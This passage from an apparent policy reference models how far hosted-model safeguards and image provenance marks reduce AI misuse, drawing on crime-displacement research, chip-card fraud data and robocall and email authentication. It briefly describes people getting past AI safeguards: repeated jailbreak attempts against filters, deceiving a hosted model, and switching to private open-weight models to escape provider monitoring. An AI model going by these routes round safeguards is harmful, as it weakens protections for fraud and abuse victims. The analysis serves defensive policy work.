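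But this difference is more between types of crime than between AI and older systems. The thief who took $1 million from a Chinese investor had to deceive only two parties by email, and the attackers who targeted the Egyptian politician Ahmed Eltantawy needed only one unprotected web visit. Much AI misuse, such as scam letters, nudifier businesses and fraudulent music streams, also depends on volume. A dangerous answer from a model is rarely enough to cause a disaster, because the person still has to get materials and carry out the work, which gives others a chance to stop them.

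### What the rollouts show about displacement

Caller ID most strongly supports the view that a safeguard does little until coverage is nearly complete. By 2024 most of the robocalls that researchers recorded carried a signature, so robocallers evidently had little trouble getting one. Email supports the view only partly. A forger who can't use a bank's real domain can register a similar one, but the victim then has a chance to notice the wrong address.

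The HTTPS rollout supports the view that attackers end up worse off when they have to switch methods, because eavesdroppers lost an easy way to read many people's traffic at once. Phishing continued, but it was never an easy substitute for mass surveillance.

Both patterns have appeared in AI misuse. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied other forums after MrDeepFakes closed and Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. They compared sections for sexual deepfakes with sections for other pornography to estimate what would have happened without these events. People shared and requested more deepfakes, and some forums gained new contributors. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity spread to other sites and did not fall overall. The forums' users already knew what they wanted and where to ask for it, so one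 closure disrupted them little.

Users may have lost more from the bans on model-download sites. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* had earlier counted 33,804 Civitai models made to imitate real people, and users re-uploaded about 5,000 to Hugging Face, or roughly 15% if the two counts cover the same kind of model. Others may remain on private drives or smaller sites. But 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that makers of such models were running out of easy places to host them. That matters most for casual users, who may never look beyond a well-known site.

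## Estimating the protection that partial adoption gives

Two short formulas can turn the evidence from these rollouts into rough estimates. The first gives the share of AI-generated media that marks label usefully, and the second gives the share of harm that safeguards on hosted models prevent. With inputs that fit the evidence, the estimates are that marks usefully label 8% to 61% of ordinary AI-generated images and that hosted safeguards reduce casual fraud by 13% to 65%. For a determined group with an equally good open-weight model, the second formula gives an estimate of zero.

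### Useful coverage of marks

A mark helps only if a tool adds it, it survives the journey, and someone at the other end acts on it:

useful coverage = share marked at origin × share of marks that survive × share of receivers that act

useful coverage = a × s × v

Suppose that AI tools mark 800 of every 1,000 images they make, so a is 0.8. Half of the marks survive (s = 0.5), which leaves 400 marked images. Half of the platforms that receive them show a label (v = 0.5), so viewers see a label on 200:

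0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2

The lowest inputs leave the most room for improvement. If every AI tool added marks, useful coverage would rise only from 20% to 25%. It would double to 40% if either every mark survived or every platform acted on the marks it received.

Multiplying the three shares assumes that they are unrelated, which may be wrong. Useful coverage in the example is 40% if the same platforms preserve marks and show labels, but zero if the platforms that show labels receive only files that have lost their marks.

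### The reduction in harm from hosted safeguards

The second formula compares a world in which hosted models have safeguards with one in which they have none:

reduction in harm = share of harmful use that begins on protected services × share stopped there × (1 − share of those stopped who move to an unprotected path × how harmful they are there relative to before)

R = c × e × (1 − d × q)

If 90 of 100 equally harmful fraud attempts begin on hosted models (c = 0.9), safeguards that stop 80% of those (e = 0.8) stop 72. People retry half of the 72 on an open-weight model (d = 0.5), where each attempt does 70% as much harm (q = 0.7). These 36 retries do as much harm as about 25 of the original attempts, so the safeguards reduce total harm by about 47%.

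| Case | c | e | d | q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of those stopped move | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.47 |
| Everyone stopped moves | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.22 |
| Everyone moves and does equal harm | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone moves and does more harm | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | −0.14 |

The case with R at zero resembles a determined attacker who has an equally good open-weight model. The attacker never gives up, so d is 1, and the open-weight model does everything the attacker needs, so q is 1. The filters stop 72 attempts, but all 72 then succeed on the open-weight model. Better filters would not help, since R stays at zero even if e rises to 0.99.

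A negative R is malign displacement. It could happen if an offender switches to a privately run model from a hosted one whose provider would have noticed them partway through and warned the victims, as Anthropic could with the extortion campaign it found in 2025. Someone who runs a model privately can continue for longer without being noticed.

R rises in proportion to c and e, so a 10% relative improvement in the filters raises it by 10%. The effect of cutting q depends on how much of the prevented harm returns by the other route. With d at 0.5 and q at 0.7, cutting q by 10% raises R by only about 5%. With d at 1, the same cut raises R by 23%. The two effects are equal when d × q is 0.5, meaning that half of the prevented harm returns. Above that point, cutting q raises R more than an equal proportional improvement in the filters does.

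The formula leaves out diffusion of benefits, where a safeguard also discourages people it could not have stopped. It also treats everyone the safeguards stop as equally likely to move to another model. But filters catch careless people most easily, and those people are probably the least likely to look for an alternative, so it is better to estimate R separately for each kind of offender.

### What crime research suggests about d

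Guerette and Bowers' 2009 review, *Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits*, reports that evaluators saw signs of displacement 26% of the time. This figure is not a value for d, which is the share of offenders who move. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement. Many of the studies had weak designs, and most did not allow the crime that moved to be compared with the crime prevented.

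The research also includes little evidence on the kind of displacement most relevant to AI. Switching from a hosted model to an open-weight one is a change of method, which criminologists call tactical displacement. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, evaluators looked for it in only 49 of 572 checks and found it in 11, or 22%. They found movement to different targets more often, in 33% of checks.

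Interviews come closer to measuring d because they give a share of offenders. In Bennett and Wright's 1984 study, 43% of burglars said they would look for another opportunity if something stopped them from committing a burglary. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. What burglars tell an interviewer may differ from what they do.

Engine immobilisers, which stop a car from starting without its own key, spread slowly because the European Union required them in every new car but not in those already on the road. *The engine immobiliser* estimates that the device reduced car theft by 40%, after allowing for thieves who moved to unprotected cars. Preventing one theft meant fitting 34 cars at €50 each, or €1,700. Kriven and Ziersch (2007), in *New Car Security and Shifting Vehicle Theft Patterns in Australia*, found that thefts of new cars fell after a similar Australian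 rule, while thieves shifted towards older models.

These results show that a safeguard can do a lot of good even when some offenders switch to unprotected targets. But thieves had fewer unprotected cars to choose from each year because old cars were scrapped. Unprotected AI models won't disappear in this way, because downloaded copies do not wear out.

### Payment fraud after chip cards

Chip cards offer a closer comparison with online fraud. The chip produces a unique code for each payment, which makes a copied card much harder to use in a shop that reads chips. The chip does not protect payments online or by phone, where a thief needs only the card details.

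Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, measured in-person and remote card fraud early in the American rollout of chip cards. Between 2015 and 2016, the share of in-person card spending that used chips rose from 3.2% to 26.4%. In-person fraud fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion, but remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Fraud as a share of all card spending hardly changed.

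The rise in remote fraud was larger than the fall in in-person fraud, partly because people were spending more online. Comparing fraud rates removes that growth. In-person fraud cost 12.17 cents per $100 of spending in 2015. Remote fraud cost 15.5 cents, according to King (2019), in *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment*. If neither rate had changed, each type of fraud would have cost about $3.79 billion in 2016. In-person fraud was therefore about $0.88 billion lower than expected, and remote fraud about $0.78 billion higher:

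0.78 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 0.89

If chips caused both changes, fraud by another route offset 89% of the prevented loss. This figure is an estimate of d × q in the formula, because it combines how many fraudsters switched routes with how much they then stole.

This estimate of d × q is probably too high. Fumiko Hayashi, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, found that remote fraud on debit cards was already rising before chips arrived. On the networks run by Visa, Mastercard and Discover, it grew from 14.3 to 16.9 cents per $100 between 2013 and 2015, or 1.3 cents a year. If all remote card fraud would have kept rising at that pace without chips, the estimate falls to about 0.53. In-person fraud had been rising too, and allowing for that would lower the estimate further. Gerdes and colleagues caution that two years of data support only limited conclusions.

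Hayashi gives two reasons why remote fraud on American debit cards did not jump as it did in other countries. Companies already had better defences for online payments when chips arrived, and criminals could still copy cards. American cards kept their magnetic stripe, so a criminal could put stolen data on a fake card with a deliberately damaged chip, and a shop's terminal might then read the stripe instead. The Kansas City Fed reports that counterfeit fraud on those networks fell from 9.0 cents per $100 in 2015 to 6.6 in 2017, then rose to 9.1 in 2021. By 2022, nearly 90% of in-person debit card payments used the chip.

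A low d can be a bad sign, because offenders have no reason to move if they can still get past the safeguard. The state-sponsored hackers who kept using Claude in 2025 may be an example, since they could deceive the hosted model and did not need to switch.

Electronic Payments International reports that British losses from remote card fraud rose by 243% between 2001 and 2008, while online shopping grew by 524%. Much of the increase in fraud could therefore have happened without any displacement. The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* puts total card fraud at 0.12% of spending in 2008, down from 0.14% in 2004. This is a modest net improvement of about a seventh, and chips may not explain all of it.

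Later results were more encouraging. In France, 73% of merchants came to support an extra identity check for online payments, and King reports that remote fraud rates fell sharply in 2016 and 2017. British losses from remote fraud also fell in 2017, for the first time since 2011. In Australia, counterfeit fraud rose after shops had a strong reason to accept chips, because many cash machines still read the stripe. In 2017, just after the deadline for upgrading the machines, it fell to its lowest level since the rollout began. Defenders in all three countries reduced fraud by protecting the route that criminals had moved to, which they cannot do with an AI model running on someone's own computer.

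### How far street crime can stand in for online fraud

Street crime is a reasonable guide to people who misuse AI on impulse. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives the example that travellers who casually take things from hotel rooms are unlikely to seek out another hotel just because theirs has secured its alarm clocks. Someone who asks a chatbot to help with a small lie to an insurer may be just as easily discouraged. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the many users expected to lack the skill or motivation to remove an open-weight model's safeguards and the highly motivated offenders who are a greater concern.

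Evidence on street crime is a poor guide to how people who commit fraud for a living will respond, because the risk and effort of moving rise with distance on the street, while the next supplier online may be one search away. In the early 2000s, the Australian Institute of Criminology worried that displacement would be a bigger problem for electronic crime than for violent and property crime, but it had no data to test this. In *Crime displacement in digital drug markets*, Ladegaard raises the same problem for illegal websites, which others can quickly rebuild after the police remove them.

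The evidence since then is mixed. *The Network of Online Stolen Data Markets* describes sellers who protect themselves by moving between marketplaces, which suggests a high d. But *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets* found that many dealers retired shortly after Operation Onymous, a police crackdown on drug sites. The type of action also matters. Glasgow City of Science and Innovation describes research which found that arrests reduced denial-of-service attacks, the kind that booters sell, for only about two weeks. But when the FBI took down booter sites' infrastructure in late 2018, the market stayed smaller for months.

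A plausible d is therefore about 0.2 to 0.6 for casual fraud and close to 1 for a committed group. The value for professional fraudsters is probably between these, since the American card figures suggest that roughly half to nine tenths of the prevented loss came back.

### Which inputs have evidence behind them

| Input | Best evidence | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| a, share marked at origin | Lists of companies that add marks | The share of all AI-generated images they produce |
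| s and v, survival and action | Audits of labels on social platforms | How each varies separately, and what happens after reposting |
| c, share starting on protected services | Reports from AI companies about their own users | How many offenders never use a hosted model |
| e, share stopped | Tests of filters and trained refusals | How many people, rather than requests, the safeguards stop |
| d, share who move | Crime research and chip cards | Almost everything specific to AI |
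| q, relative harm after moving | Measured lag of open-weight models | How a gap in ability changes the harm done |

The three rollouts are much more useful for estimating the marks formula than the misuse formula. The share of phone calls that arrive signed, just over half in August 2026, corresponds to a × s. Action can lag far behind adoption, as in email, where only about half of the popular domains with DMARC records use them to request action against failing mail. The rollouts also suggest that d is high for robocallers, since most of their calls were soon signed. But they provide no values for c or q, because a phone company does not give its callers any skill that they would lose by switching.

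Audits of AI labels measure s and v together. Indicator's March 2026 test used images from companies that add marks, so the share of images that platforms labeled approximates s × v for newly uploaded files. That share was 14% on Instagram and 67% on LinkedIn.

### Ranges for three uses

The ranges below are illustrative values chosen for this reference, not measurements. Each result runs from the case where every input is at its least favourable to the case where every input is at its most favourable. The last column shows how many percentage points the result moves when one input crosses its range and the others stay at their midpoints.

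| Use | Inputs, from least to most favourable | Result | Inputs with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling ordinary synthetic images | a 0.6–0.9; s 0.4–0.9; v 0.35–0.75 | 8–61% of images usefully labelled | s and v, about 20 points each |
| Deterring casual fraud | c 0.7–0.95; e 0.4–0.8; d 0.6–0.2; q 0.9–0.7 | 13–65% less harm | e, 22 points; d, 16 points |
| Stopping a skilled group seeking one severe outcome | c 0.5–0.9; e 0.2–0.8; d 1–0.9; q 1–0.6 | 0–33% lower chance of success | q, 13 points; e, 10 points |

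For ordinary images, the values of s and v reproduce Indicator's worst and best results. The value of a cannot reach 1 while people can run image models at home without adding marks. But even if every tool added them, the low estimate of useful coverage would rise only from 8% to 14%. Platforms have more influence over the result, and California's rules for large platforms, which take effect in January, target both s and v.

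For casual fraud, the main uncertainty is how much of it a hosted model can detect. A letter asking a customer to pay an invoice looks the same whether or not the invoice is real, so filters will miss many requests. The range for q is high because older open-weight models already write fluent letters. Most of the benefit comes from people who give up, so providers could gain by keeping d low as well as by improving their filters. A clear refusal that mentions the law might help. Glasgow City of Science and Innovation describes a British campaign that used adverts to tell young men who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. The researchers thought such messages could be a powerful way to prevent crime.

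A skilled group can try many times, so a filter's success rate against single requests overstates e. In Anthropic's tests of its filters, 4.4% of the prompts designed to trick the model succeeded. If each attempt had that chance independently, the filters would stop all of a group's attempts with a probability of:

- 0.956¹⁰ ≈ 64% after 10 attempts
- 0.956⁵⁰ ≈ 11% after 50 attempts

Real attempts are not independent. A group that finds one working trick can reuse it, while a provider may notice the group's failed attempts and close its account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, which would also lower e.

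The most favourable result for the skilled group, a 33% reduction, would cut a 3% chance of success to 2%. That is worth having if the outcome is mass death, but most of the risk would remain. The reduction also depends on the group losing something when it switches. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that the largest open-weight models take considerable expertise to run and adapt, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers, and a skilled group may well be one of them.

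### How q changes as open-weight models catch up

In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones and that the gap was shrinking. More recent estimates range from about three to eight months. The effect on q depends on the task. A shorter lag changes little for scam letters. For a new skill that only the best hosted model has, q starts near 0 and rises towards 1 as open-weight models acquire it.

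Suppose that attackers could misuse a new hacking skill for 24 months, with the potential harm spread evenly over that time. If open-weight models take six months to match the skill, q is 0 for the first six months and 1 for the rest, so it averages 0.75. With c at 0.9, e at 0.8 and d at 1, R is 0.18. If the lag shrinks to three months, q averages 0.875 and R falls to 0.09. The protection shrinks in proportion to the lag because d is 1, meaning that attackers always switch.

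If defenders use the head start to fix the weaknesses that the skill exploits, q stays below 1 even after open-weight models catch up. Defences against biological weapons may have no equivalent of a software update. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that open-weight models could soon cross critical capability thresholds, and that no current method reliably prevents people from misusing or altering them. If the models cross those thresholds before better methods arrive, the realistic range for a skilled group will move towards zero.

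### When marks make people easier to deceive

Useful coverage cannot fall below zero, but the effect of marks on viewers can. Let b be the share of AI-generated images that viewers would mistake for real ones if no labels existed. Once viewers expect labels, they may trust unlabelled pictures more, which raises that share by t. If nobody falls for a labelled image, and U is useful coverage, labels make viewers worse off on balance when:

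t > b × U ÷ (1 − U)

With b at 0.5 and U at 0.2, labels do more harm than good if t, the increase in viewers' chance of believing an unlabelled fake, is more than 12.5 percentage points. With U at 0.08, an increase of just over 4 points is enough. With U at 0.61, labels cannot do more harm than good, because viewers would have to believe more than 100% of unlabelled fakes. False trust is therefore most dangerous while coverage is low. The browser padlock shows that people read too much into such signs, but it does not provide a value for t.

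When forgers avoid marks, U is 0 for their images, so any increase in trust in unlabelled images helps them. Suppose a feed contains 950 ordinary AI-generated images, of which platforms label 20%, and 50 deliberate fakes without marks. If b is 0.5 and t is 0.05, viewers believe 57 fewer of the ordinary images but 2.5 more of the deliberate fakes. The labels would still do net harm if believing a deliberate fake were more than about 23 times as harmful as believing an ordinary image. That is quite possible if most of the ordinary images are jokes or decoration and the deliberate fakes are meant to steal money.
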